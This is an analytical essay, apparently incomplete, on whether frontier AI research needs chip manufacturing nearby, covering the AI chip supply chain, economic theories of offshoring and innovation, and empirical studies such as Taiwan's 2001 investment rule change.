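# Does frontier AI research depend on nearby hardware manufacturing?

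## What would it mean for AI research to depend on nearby hardware manufacturing?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organization that trains them. The strongest models come mostly from labs in the United States, which train them on specialized processors made mostly in Taiwan, some 10,000 kilometers from San Francisco. People disagree about whether a country or a company can stay at the front of AI research when its chips are made so far away. Some think that research declines when the factories are somewhere else. Others think that research can do fine at any distance as long as the chips keep arriving, and worry only that deliveries could stop.

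Policy arguments about chips often treat these two claims as one. Following a single chip from design to training run makes it easier to see which claim a given fact supports.

### One chip, from design to training run

Here, "chip" means an AI chip, a processor specialized for AI work. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and the Ascend, made by the Chinese company Huawei. Compute is the processing capacity these chips provide for training and running models.

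American companies do most AI chip design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the main designers. Broadcom works jointly with large datacenter operators such as Google. Nvidia is fabless, meaning it designs chips but owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). These companies have their headquarters in the United States, but their workforces are more international. Nvidia had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, 31,000 of them in research and development, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, told the White House that only 27% of the world's design activity for all kinds of chips takes place in the United States.

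The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of compute, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in the fab and yields logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The fab makes those dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Chipmakers name each generation of process after a length (4 nanometers, then 3, then 2). A smaller number means a newer process, but the lengths no longer match the size of every feature on the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm-class process, and their successor, Rubin, moves to 3 nm.

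Some of this work now happens in the United States. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The industry analyst Handel Jones estimates that TSMC makes about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona and 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, which gives Arizona 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply. His estimate appears in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Not all of the Arizona chips are for AI, since Apple expects more than 100 million from the Phoenix fab in 2026 for phones, tablets and watches.

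A logic die also needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits right next to the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make this memory, as does the American firm Micron. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of what designers spent on chip components. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

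Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one closely connected unit. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This happens about eight weeks before the chip ships. By the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Despite this growth, four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory did more than fabs to limit the number of AI chips that year, though public argument tends to be about fabs.

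Packaging also complicates the idea of an American-made chip, because dies made in Phoenix still go to Taiwan for it. TSMC has been adding packaging plants in Taiwan, including one that opened in Chiayi (TrendForce, 2025). *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports that the company began early construction on a packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026 and plans to open one there by 2029. Until then, an AI chip made in Arizona for a Texas datacenter will cross the Pacific twice unless an outside firm packages it in the United States.

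The next step is building the servers. Nvidia hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble and test its products. One Blackwell system links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single liquid-cooled design. Taiwanese assemblers have opened plants in Texas, California and Tennessee, but these still rely heavily on parts from Taiwan, China, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to a DIGITIMES analyst in Mexico Business News' *AI Drives Global Shift in Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Some assembly also happens in Mexico. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its datacenter revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

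The servers are installed in datacenters, where the chips are first used for AI research. About half of the world's datacenter capacity is in the United States, and much of the rest is in China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the cloud market. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own large datacenters and rent much of their compute from firms like these. Training sets a model's parameters, first by pre-training on a large body of data and then by post-training to refine its behavior. Inference is running the finished model. OpenAI used around 10,000 AI chips to train the version of ChatGPT launched in late 2022. By early 2025, companies were building clusters of 100,000 or more.

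So the two ends of the chain, design and model training, are largely American, and nearly everything between them happens in Asia.

### Four ways to depend

Someone who says that American AI research depends on hardware manufacturing may mean that without it researchers lose knowledge, that they improve more slowly, that skilled people leave, or that somebody can cut off the supply of chips.

The argument from learning rests on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly pick up by working alongside others. If research depends on this knowledge, a country that loses its factories will eventually do worse research, even if it can buy all the chips it wants. The management scholars Gary Pisano and Willy Shih call a place's shared suppliers, skills and know-how its industrial commons. Evidence for the argument would be designers or labs whose work got worse after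 they lost contact with production, compared with similar ones that kept it. Long success by firms that never owned a factory would count against it.

Chipmaking involves learning on the job. The American Affairs essay *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* describes how fabs improve as they process more wafers. But it also describes how Intel and TSMC perfect a process at one fab and then copy the equipment and steps exactly at others, so at least part of the learning can be transferred between sites. All of this is knowledge of how to make chips, and it would take separate evidence to show whether any of it helps someone train a better model.

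A lab might fall behind even without losing any knowledge, because distance makes each round of improvement take longer. Evidence of this would be a shorter gap between a new process, a new chip and a new model where the teams are close together. The 16 weeks between die and shipment don't show this, because nearly all of that time is spent making the chip and a flight adds perhaps a day or two.

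Arizona's lag behind Taiwan settles little on its own, though it looks like more promising evidence. Phoenix should reach 3 nm in the second half of 2027, by which time TSMC expects to be making 1.6 nm chips in Taiwan. One reported cause is that chipmakers prefer to start new processes near their research labs, as the argument from speed predicts. The other is that Taiwan's rules keep overseas fabs at least one generation behind, which would produce a lag even if distance made no difference. Nvidia also doesn't need to wait for 3 nm chips from an American fab. It expected to begin shipping Rubin, which uses 3 nm chips, by January 2027, months before Phoenix is due to make any.

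The talent argument is that skilled people follow factories, because factories hire and train them. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, by the City of Phoenix's count. The argument would gain support if AI researchers moved toward fabs, or away from places that lost them. But the main labs that Carpinelli and colleagues list are American, Chinese and, in one case, French. None is Taiwanese or South Korean, although those two places make most of the advanced logic and memory chips. The list covers only the biggest labs at one point in time, and money also attracts labs. It counts against the simple version of the argument, but a narrower version about hardware engineers could still be true.

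Finally, research could depend on nearby manufacturing for access to hardware, because a war, a law or a richer buyer can cut off the supply. American export controls have already restricted China's supply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion, before new controls effectively closed that market. A few months later the US began to require a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments. American labs could also lose supply if, say, China blockaded Taiwan. Whether research fell behind after such a cut or kept pace using stockpiles, rented compute or weaker chips would be evidence of how much access matters.

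The timing of harm to research helps distinguish lost access to chips from lost learning. Lost learning should harm research even while chips are still arriving on schedule, and the harm should persist after a factory comes back. Lost access does not harm research until shipments stop, and research should mostly recover once they resume.

### How near is nearby?

Co-location, the practice of placing research and production close together, can refer to one site, one country or a group of allied countries.

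If "nearby" means on one site, a researcher can walk to the production line. TSMC comes close to this by preferring to start new processes near its research lab. If it means in the same country, the distances can still be long. Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara are nearly 1,000 kilometers from the fabs in Phoenix, so an engineer has to fly there to see a wafer. Manufacturing in the same country would keep foreign governments from cutting off the supply, but only if the packaging were done there too. If "nearby" includes allied countries, it covers South Korean memory and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan is a close partner of the United States, though not a treaty ally. If Taiwan counts as allied, AI hardware is already "nearby" and the argument is over which partners are safe.

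For learning and speed, the relevant distance is presumably how far an engineer has to travel. For access, it is the number of borders and sea lanes between the fab and the datacenter. A new fab can therefore improve access a lot while hardly helping learning.

The Arizona project is the largest attempt to bring production into the same country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts it at $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants, and TSMC also plans a research and development center there. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment was due to go into the second fab at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027. The city expects Arizona to hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the announced fabs are complete.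 The completion date is unclear, as the fifth fab, where construction began on December 4, 2026, has no public production date.

### Three positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association holds that production must be nearby, meaning in the same country. It told the White House in March 2025 that keeping American leadership in AI will require strong chip research, design and manufacturing together, and it pointed out that the American share of world fab capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. The association's members want tax credits for building fabs, so they have a financial interest in this view. The decline also supports their case less than it seems to, because American firms came to dominate AI chip design during the same decades. The harm might arrive late, but that argument needs an estimate of how late. The association also asks for research and workforce exchanges with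 allied nations, which suggests that it does not think all of this work has to happen in the United States.

Nvidia takes the opposite view, that design and production can be separated. This view relies on modularity, the degree to which engineers can design a product without knowing how the factory will make it. Nvidia says that not running its own factories avoids their cost and risk and lets it concentrate on design, quality, marketing and customer support. It reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August 2026, up 106% in a year. Its engineers do practice co-design, developing AI models, hardware, networking and software with each other in mind, but they leave manufacturing to other companies. Nvidia's success shows that the separation can work for a designer with enormous orders and a very good foundry, though a smaller firm might not get the same attention from TSMC. Location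 still matters to Nvidia, which is expanding its supply chain, now mainly in Asia, into the United States and Latin America.

The American Affairs essay comes nearest to the view that what matters is secure access rather than distance. It accepts that separating chip design from manufacturing works better, because a giant foundry that pools orders from many designers beats a company that tunes its own fab to its own chips. Its example is Intel, which had long designed and made its own chips but by April 2024 was outsourcing roughly 30% of its wafers. The essay warns that nearly every leading American designer relies on one company in Taiwan. It argues that Washington should keep Intel's foundry business alive so that someone can make advanced chips in the United States if that supply is cut off, but that there is no security case for subsidizing Intel's design business.

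Their main concern is the Defense Department's chip supply, not frontier labs, so applying the argument to AI research takes an extra step. They also want TSMC to mirror its leading-edge process development in the United States, as well as its production, though a country that only wanted a safe supply of today's chips would not need the process development.

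## Why might research suffer when production moves away?

A war that stopped chip shipments would obviously slow AI training, but it is harder to explain why research would suffer if chips kept arriving on time. Researchers might lose skills they can only maintain near a factory, or they might keep the skills but lose the incentive to use them. Some trade economists instead expect research to benefit when production moves abroad, because the move frees people and money for it.

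### Losing the ability

Pisano and Shih (2009), in *Restoring American Competitiveness*, made the best-known case that research ability suffers when production moves away. They describe an "industrial commons" of skills spread across many companies and universities, named after the village pasture that all farmers used and none owned. One example is thin-film deposition, the laying of very thin layers of material on a surface, which makers of chips, disk drives, solar panels and displays all use. Giving up such a skill may make sense for one company and still leave its neighbors worse off. Shih told *Harvard Magazine* that earlier companies had let capabilities go because they "didn't matter to them individually at the time", though these turned out to be critical for entering important new technologies.

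A commons is usually local, because much technical knowledge is tacit and people share it best face to face. Pisano and Shih cite research by Lee Fleming, who found that inventors exchange far more knowledge with people nearby than with people far away. An engineer in Silicon Valley is more likely to exchange ideas with others there than with engineers in Boston. Knowledge also moves between companies mainly when people change jobs, and most people who change jobs stay in the area. Anyone can download the data from the Human Genome Project, yet the drug research based on it is concentrated around Boston, San Diego and San Francisco.

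All of this suggests that researchers do better near other researchers, but it doesn't show that they need a factory nearby. Pisano and Shih describe a chain reaction through which losing factories harms research. Process engineers, the people who work out how to make a product, keep their skills through daily contact with production, so a region that loses its production lines loses those skills too. Companies there then struggle to do research on the next generation of processes, and without new processes they eventually can't develop new products. The last step looks weakest for AI chips, since a designer can pay another company to use its new process, as Nvidia does with TSMC.

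Pisano and Shih illustrate the whole sequence with the personal computer. In the late 1980s American computer brands began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards. This seemed safe, because the brands kept the designs and sent detailed specifications. But margins were thin, so the contractors looked for more profitable work. They began assembling whole computers, then managing the supply chain, then doing the detailed engineering. By 2009 they designed and built nearly all Windows notebooks. Apple was the exception. It outsourced production but stayed deeply involved in choosing components, though Pisano and Shih wondered how long it could keep its design lead. The equivalent in AI would be TSMC or a Taiwanese server assembler gradually taking over AI chip design from Nvidia.

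Manufacturing capabilities take much longer to rebuild than to lose. When one big company outsources, its rivals often have to follow to match its costs. Jobs decline, experienced people leave the region, and students choose other fields. Suppliers then lose their customers and leave too. A company that wants to come back needs suppliers, workers and experienced managers all at once, and none of them has much reason to arrive before the others. Pisano and Shih (2012) write in *Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* that building up manufacturing capabilities can take decades. Many executives told them they would like to make more in the United States but couldn't find people such as toolmakers, maintenance technicians and skilled welders. Subsidies for one industry don't solve this. Chinese solar panel makers had government money, but they were also close to Asia's electronics suppliers,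 and no amount of aid to an American solar company would have moved those suppliers.

TSMC's fabs in Arizona suggest that "decades" may be too pessimistic when a country can bring in a company that already has the skills. Pisano and Shih would probably not object, since they argued in 2009 that factories owned by Toyota or BMW strengthen the American commons as much as American-owned ones do. Still, most of TSMC's production and packaging is in Taiwan, so only part of a commons has come back so far.

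### When does the factory matter?

The 2009 article reads at times as if every industry needs its factories close by. In 2012, Pisano and Shih narrowed the claim with a matrix that classifies industries by two properties.

One factor is modularity, the degree to which design can be separated from production. At one extreme, people can write software or music without understanding how copies will be made. At the other, every new product in biotechnology or advanced materials needs its own manufacturing process, which the designer has to understand. Many industries fall in between and rely on design rules, which set the limits of what a given process can make. A designer who follows the rules can be fairly confident that the factory can make the product. The rules constrain designers more as designs approach those limits.

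The other property is the maturity of the process, meaning how much it has evolved and how much it can still improve. A process's age is only a rough guide to its maturity. DuPont's scientists discovered the fiber Kevlar in the 1960s, and the company then spent 15 years and $500 million learning to manufacture and weave it.

Combining the two gives four cases:

- **Pure product innovation** (modular, mature). Design and production have little to teach each other and the process has little left to gain, so outsourcing makes sense. Many kinds of chips are the example here.
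- **Pure process innovation** (modular, immature). The process is improving fast, but design rules keep it separate from the product. High-density flexible circuits, the bendable wiring that connects components in an iPad, belong here. A designer can safely hire a contract manufacturer, though much of the value may then go to the contractor.
- **Process-embedded innovation** (not modular, mature). The process is old, but small changes to it alter the product in ways that are hard to predict. In high-end fashion, the way a worker sews a seam changes how a garment hangs. One European luxury clothing company used only local fabric suppliers because its designers and the suppliers' engineers needed to talk almost constantly.
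- **Process-driven innovation** (not modular, immature). The process is changing quickly and every change affects the product. Biotech drugs are large proteins, too complex for ordinary chemical synthesis, and drugs such as Herceptin would never have left the laboratory without new ways of growing mammalian cells.

Separation is most dangerous in the last case. Pisano and Shih describe a biotech company that hired a manufacturer halfway around the world after comparing capital costs, with almost no input from its own process scientists. The contractor was competent and experienced but had trouble scaling up production. Shortages hurt the biotech company's share price, and another company eventually bought it.

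Pisano and Shih name TSMC and the fabless company Qualcomm in their discussion of pure product innovation. Their 2009 table of American losses had listed "fabless" chips as already lost, but that table was about what the United States could still manufacture, and companies like Qualcomm were thriving even though their chips were made elsewhere. So the two best-known advocates of nearby manufacturing regarded much of the chip industry as an exception to their own argument.

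An industry can also lose its modularity, which Pisano and Shih call "demodularization". For decades Boeing had subcontractors around the world build large pieces of its jetliners, then put them together in Washington State. With the 787 Dreamliner it switched from aluminum alloys to carbon-fiber composites. The old design rules couldn't fully account for how stress passes through a whole aircraft made of the new material. Boeing didn't get this right at first and had trouble joining the pieces, among them a horizontal stabilizer from Italy and a wing box from Japan. The program needed major redesign and ran very late. The distances were the same as before, but nobody yet had reliable design rules for the new material.

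Companies take this kind of risk because it can lead to larger advances. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, research on products with independent parts is more predictable but tends to yield small improvements, while tightly coupled parts make research riskier and more likely to produce breakthroughs. The firms at the front of an industry are therefore the most likely to break its design rules, so a matrix drawn up for the whole industry may not describe them.

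### Losing the incentive

A company can also stop working on a technology its engineers understand well. Erica Fuchs, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has developed this argument with several co-authors. Countries differ in wages, yields (the share of output that works), machine downtime, material prices and how work is organized. These differences change which design is cheapest, and so which one is worth developing.

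Suppose a company can make a component in two ways (the costs here are invented). The new design combines two parts into one, which saves assembly work but is hard to fabricate. The old design needs workers to assemble the parts. In the United States, the new design costs $80 and the old one $100, so the company has good reason to keep improving the new one. In Asia, the old design costs $60 because assembly is cheap, and the new one costs $85 because the plant gets worse yields. The company moves production to Asia and makes the old design. Its American engineers know as much as before, but the new design is now the more expensive choice, even if the company makes it at home. Fuchs and Kirchain (2010), in *Design for Location?*, found this pattern among makers of optoelectronic components, which link electronics with light signals.

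In the example, the company gives up whatever the new design would have led to. That loss may show up only much later, because both designs serve today's customers equally well.

Research doesn't always suffer when production moves away. *Carnegie Mellon's Erica Fuchs Discusses How Global Redistribution of Manufacturing Is Changing* (2014), a university press release about her paper in *Science*, contrasts small firms that work on early-stage products with makers of car bodies. The small firms often sell too little to fill one efficient plant, let alone one on each continent. Car companies sell enough to run several regional plants, and they don't have the same trouble separating design from manufacturing. They can even profit from differences between countries by developing different products for each.

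The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is incentives, a grant or a large government order for the new design could restart the research fairly soon, because the people who can do it are still there. If the problem is ability, money alone will do little until the region has rebuilt its skills. An incentive problem can also become an ability problem, because engineers who spend ten years on the old design will not stay experts on the new one.

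### Freeing people and money

The more optimistic view goes back to the economist Raymond Vernon, who argued in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966) that companies first make a new product close to its market. They don't yet know its final specifications, so quick communication with customers and suppliers matters more to them than cost. Once the product is standardized, cost matters more and production moves, eventually to poorer countries. AI chips don't fit this theory well. They change with every generation and their biggest buyers are American, so the theory would predict factories in the United States. One possible explanation is that chip designers can write down what they need, while Vernon's early producers had to talk it through.

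*Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) examines what happens to research after production moves, a question Vernon didn't address. In its model, a rich "North" invents products and a poorer "South" learns to copy them and make them more cheaply. Northern workers either do research or make goods. When the South takes over a product, the Northern workers who made it become available for other work, and in the long run some of them go into research.

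In the long run, the growth rate of the number of products, *g*, satisfies

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(h-g)\,\frac{g+\mu}{g} = g+\mu+\rho$$

The left side is the yearly profit from a new product as a share of what it cost to develop. The right side is the return that investors demand, including compensation for the risk that a Southern firm copies the product. Here *h* is how fast the number of products would grow if every Northern worker did research, *μ* is the yearly rate at which the South copies Northern products, and *ρ* measures how impatient consumers are. Companies charge 1/*α* times their production cost.

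Suppose *h* = 10%, *ρ* = 5% and *α* = 1/2, so that companies charge double their cost. If the South copies nothing, *g* is 2.5% a year and a quarter of Northern workers do research. If the South copies Northern products at 5% a year, *g* rises to 3.9% and 39% of Northern workers do research, although the North makes only about 44% of all products. Copying makes each invention riskier, but it also leaves fewer Northern companies competing for Northern workers, so each one produces and sells more. In this model, the extra profit outweighs the risk.

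The result depends on what Grossman and Helpman assume about knowledge. In their model, researchers become more productive as the North develops more products, but they learn nothing from making them. This assumption rules out the loss that Pisano and Shih worry about. The same equation can be used to estimate how large that loss would have to be to cancel the gain in growth. If copying stays at 5% a year and researchers become less productive when factories leave, *h* falls. Growth drops back to 2.5% when *h* reaches about 6.7%, which means that researchers have lost a third of their productivity. A smaller loss would leave the North ahead, and other numbers would give a different threshold. The model also favors the optimists by including only one kind of labor, so any machine operator can become a researcher. If few of them can in practice, the gain shrinks and a smaller loss of productivity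 would cancel it.

In *Offshoring and Product Innovation*, Naghavi and Ottaviano (2009) built a growth model in which laboratories get less feedback from plants abroad. Companies in the model choose where to produce based on production and transport costs, without considering the effect on research. They may therefore move production even when this slows growth at home, and competition doesn't correct the mistake. Losses from weaker feedback are most likely when the home country is large, particularly in industries where research is cheap and products differ strongly.

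Pisano and Shih accept that countries should shed old activities, and note that the United States would otherwise still be mostly agricultural. But they argue that new industries often need the commons of old ones. General Motors had to buy the battery for its Chevy Volt from South Korea, because rechargeable batteries had followed consumer electronics to Asia. Americans could not move the resources freed from consumer electronics into electric-car batteries on equal terms, because the relevant skills had left along with laptop and phone production. The optimists' case for AI therefore depends on whether training frontier models requires skills that people learn by making chips.

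In *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?*, Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026) use patents to tell the mechanisms apart. If moving production reduces a company's ability to innovate, patents should fall on the goods that moved, especially patents on manufacturing processes, which depend most on contact with the factory. If it reduces the incentive to innovate, patents on new products should fall, while process patents may hold up because the company has to adapt its methods to the new site. If it frees resources, patents should rise on the goods the company still makes at home. The Taiwanese electronics firms they studied fit the second and third descriptions better than the first.

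### Three links in AI

Pisano and Shih also suggest questions managers can ask to place their own industry in the matrix. How much do manufacturing processes constrain the design? Would a minor change in the process alter the product? Can people describe the design without mentioning the process? When did the process last change in a major way, and how much are companies spending to improve it? We can ask these questions about three links in frontier AI.

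In the link between models and chips, the product is the model, and the chips are the equipment that makes it. A researcher can describe most of a model as mathematics and software without mentioning a chip, which suggests high modularity. Replacing one chip with another of the same type should make almost no difference. But the hardware constrains the model's design. For example, a chip's memory limits how much of a model it can hold. Nvidia also practices co-design, which it would have little reason to do if models and chips were unrelated. The equipment is also far from mature, since new generations arrive every year or two. This link probably lies between pure process innovation and process-driven innovation.

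**From chip design to fab.** Until the late 1970s, chip design and manufacturing had very low modularity. Each chip company produced design files that only its own manufacturing process could read, according to Kuan and West (2021) in *Interfaces Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*. Researchers at Caltech, with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, then made the two more modular by developing an interface that let one organization design a chip and another fabricate it.

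The manufacturing process for AI chips is not mature, since TSMC keeps moving to newer generations. That puts AI chips under pure process innovation, not in the mature group where Pisano and Shih put many chips in 2012. Outsourcing is still reasonable for pure process innovation, but this is less certain at the limits of the design rules, where the most advanced chips are. Advanced packaging might also do to chips what composites did to the 787, because the parts it joins come from different companies and affect each other.

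**From fab to datacenter.** A datacenter operator needs to know how much power the servers draw, how much heat they give off and how they connect, all of which a supplier can write down. A small change in how a fab processes wafers mostly affects how many good chips come out, so the operator doesn't need to redesign the building. Liquid-cooled racks tie the building more closely to the equipment, but this ties the operator to the server's designer more than to the fab. The equipment changes quickly, so this link too looks like pure process innovation.

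The three mechanisms lead to different expectations at each link:

| Link | If distance erodes ability | If location changes which designs pay | If moving production frees resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to chip | Labs that work far from chip designers get less out of the same chips | Labs neglect models that would need chips Asian plants can't make profitably | Labs hire people and raise money that would otherwise have gone into factories |
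| Chip design to fab | American designers fall behind rivals near the fabs, first on the newest processes and packaging | Designers drop chips that would pay only in an American fab, though they could still design them | Fabless companies outdo companies that also have to pay for fabs |
| Fab to datacenter | Operators near the factories find and fix hardware faults sooner | Operators plan buildings around whichever servers Asian plants make most cheaply | The United States builds more datacenters than it could if it also built all the chips |

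The outlook in the middle column is less bleak for AI chips than for the component in the invented example. Chip designers use TSMC mainly because it makes the most advanced chips well, and low wages are a minor reason. Manufacturing there may encourage American designers to try ambitious designs that no American fab could have produced.

Losing manufacturing skills would weaken AI research only if chip designers learn things from the fab that they can't learn at a distance, and AI researchers need that knowledge to train better models. If either condition fails, having the fab in Taiwan does AI researchers little harm, even if the other holds.

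## Do firms innovate less after they move production away?

Firms that move production abroad differ from firms that don't, which makes the effect on research hard to measure. A company whose products sell well may open a plant in China to make more of them and hire engineers at home to improve them. Its offshoring and patents then rise together, though neither caused the other. A company that is losing customers may close its factory and cut its research budget. The closure then appears to have reduced research, when falling sales caused both. Economists call this problem selection. To avoid it, they look for cases where factors unrelated to a firm's own prospects determined whether it moved production.

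### American firms without factories

Fort, Keller and colleagues (2020), in *Colocation of Production and Innovation*, linked US Census records on every private non-farm workplace to patents and research spending from 1977 to 2016. They matched 64% of the nearly 3 million patents granted to American firms in that period. Firms with at least one factory in the United States had 91% of the matched patents in 1977 and 54% in 2016. Of the 46% held by other firms in 2016, 28 percentage points belonged to firms that had not owned an American factory at any time since 1977, and 18 to firms that had once owned one. Factory owners' share of research spending also fell, from 99% to 59%.

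Software does not seem to explain the shift. Patents related to manufactured goods still made up 84% of the total in 2016, down from 92%, and factory owners' share of these patents fell about as much as their share of all patents. Firms without factories were therefore inventing goods that still had to be manufactured. Factory owners also patented at nearly double their 1977 rate in 2016, but other firms' patenting grew faster, according to the National Academies' *Colocation of Production and Innovation* (2022), the proceedings of a workshop where Teresa Fort presented the research.

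The closest evidence on this question comes from former manufacturers, which Fort and colleagues grouped by when they closed their last American factory. Patenting declined among firms that left manufacturing before 1997. In three of the four later groups, it rose both before and after the firms left. In the other, which left between 2002 and 2006, it fell after 2001. Patenting grew most among firms that left between 2007 and 2011. These were mostly computer and electronics makers, and their imports from China surged at the same time, so they probably moved assembly there and kept inventing in the United States.

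This evidence shows that research doesn't always collapse when a firm closes its last factory, but it can't show how much these firms would have patented if they had kept their factories. The firms that gave them up may also have been the ones that needed them least.

### Plants and labs within five miles

Other results from the same data favor keeping production close. Fort and colleagues looked at firms that had both factories and research sites, between 3,500 and 5,000 firms in each census year. These were about 0.1% of all firms but had just over 40% of patents in 2012. The economists compared each firm with itself in different years, as the distance between its closest factory and research site changed. A firm received about 12% more patents when the two were within 5 miles of each other than when they were more than 60 miles apart. At 5 to 60 miles, the gain was about 8%. Other inventors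 also cited the firm's patents more often when the sites were close.

These estimates are uncertain. Each gain has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the drop from 12% to 8% may not be real. When the economists compared different firms and accounted for past patents, the gain from being within 5 miles shrank to about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many firms also have no patents in a given period, and the method for including those zeros makes the exact percentages unreliable. The "research site" category is also loose, since it includes corporate headquarters and telecommunications offices.

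In his workshop slides, *Discussion of "Colocation of Production and Innovation"*, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom (2021) asked whether closeness between production and research causes more innovation or is "just a consequence of (say) good management". A well-run firm might arrange its sites sensibly and also do better research. Bloom pointed out that if closeness is critical, a government might want tariffs and subsidies for domestic factories, but if American firms can invent at home and produce abroad, the money should go to research and education.

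Comparing each firm with itself over time partly answers Bloom's objection, because it removes differences in management quality that stay constant. It doesn't remove the effects of changes in management. A new chief executive, for example, might move the lab next to the plant and also hire better scientists. Fort and colleagues themselves raise a similar possibility, that import competition forces a firm to close a nearby plant and also leaves it less money for research.

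According to the National Academies' record, Fort replied to Bloom that firms were keeping the plants next to their labs and closing others, probably larger ones that needed a lot of labor. She said tariffs to bring those back would do little for research. If she is right, firms keep the production their researchers need, so her finding about nearby plants is consistent with her finding about former manufacturers. We could then learn little from past closures about what would happen if a firm lost a plant it wanted to keep.

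The research seems never to have got past the draft stage. Fort, Keller and colleagues (2021) marked their workshop slides as preliminary, and *On the Negative Consequences of Low-Wage Offshoring for Innovation* (Gu, Lileeva and Trefler, 2026) still cites the 2020 draft. The draft included plans for a more telling test of whether a firm's extra patents come from the places where its plants and labs are close together. Without that test, the 12% is a correlation that might reflect a real benefit of closeness.

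Even if it does, the study gives no evidence that moving chip production from Taiwan to Arizona would help designers in California. The economists put every distance above 60 miles in one category, and Taiwan and Phoenix are both much farther than that from Nvidia's headquarters.

Other economists have also found research and production in the same places. Delgado (2020), in *The co-location of innovation and production in clusters*, studied 27 groups of related American industries between 1998 and 2015 and found significant overlap in many of them, especially those that depend most on knowledge. Lan (2019), in *The Coagglomeration of Innovation and Production*, used census data on individual workplaces and found the same in most manufacturing industries. These findings could mean that researchers need factories nearby, or that labs and factories are drawn to the same skilled workers, universities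 or airports.

Drug companies show why a firm might want only some of its production near its research. Fort and colleagues report that the Danish company Novo Nordisk had seven manufacturing and four research locations around the world. Two of the research locations, one in Denmark and one in China, shared a site with production. Companies often use such shared sites to test new products and to make complex ones that need constant advice from scientists, while they make older, simpler compounds where wages are low.

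Jin Liu's *Multinational Production and Innovation in Tandem* (2024) uses tariff changes to test whether production and innovation affect each other. Tariffs change where a multinational wants to produce, and individual companies mostly don't control them. Liu found that production and innovation reinforce each other within the same foreign country or region. This is better evidence than the fact that they are often located together, and it supports the worry that research will eventually follow factories abroad. But more innovation in the host country doesn't necessarily mean less at home, since a company can open a lab in Asia without closing one in California.

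However, knowledge seems to travel well inside companies. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, found that a larger tech cluster raises the productivity of local inventors and of the same companies' inventors and plants in other clusters. The benefit to other clusters did not depend on distance. This is encouraging for a company with its own sites in several places, but it is weaker evidence about separate companies, such as Nvidia and TSMC, or about sites on different continents.

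### Taiwan's rule change

The best causal evidence comes from Taiwan, where the government decided which products companies could move to mainland China. From 1996 it barred them from investing there in many high-tech products and required special approval for any project over $50 million. Chen Shui-bian unexpectedly won the presidency in 2000 and wanted to reassure business leaders. In November 2001 his government took 122 high-tech products off the prohibited list, including laptops, mobile phones and optical drives. Taiwanese investment in China nearly tripled between 2000 and 2004.

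Branstetter and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment. A company that made both newly permitted products and other products had a reason to move production of only the first group. If its patenting then fell behind in that group, the new rules are a more likely cause than the company's management or finances, which affect all its products. China joined the World Trade Organization at about the same time, but the economists argue that this affected all electronics products similarly, so it shouldn't distort the comparison.

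The study followed 484 Taiwanese electronics firms and 181 product categories through 2011. It matched patents to products by searching patent texts for keywords, and measured offshoring by the exports of the firms' Chinese subsidiaries. A simple comparison of offshoring with patents showed a slight positive link that could easily be due to chance. The study then used only the part of the offshoring that the rule change could predict, a technique called instrumental variables. This should remove the effect of successful firms expanding everywhere at once, and the link became clearly negative.

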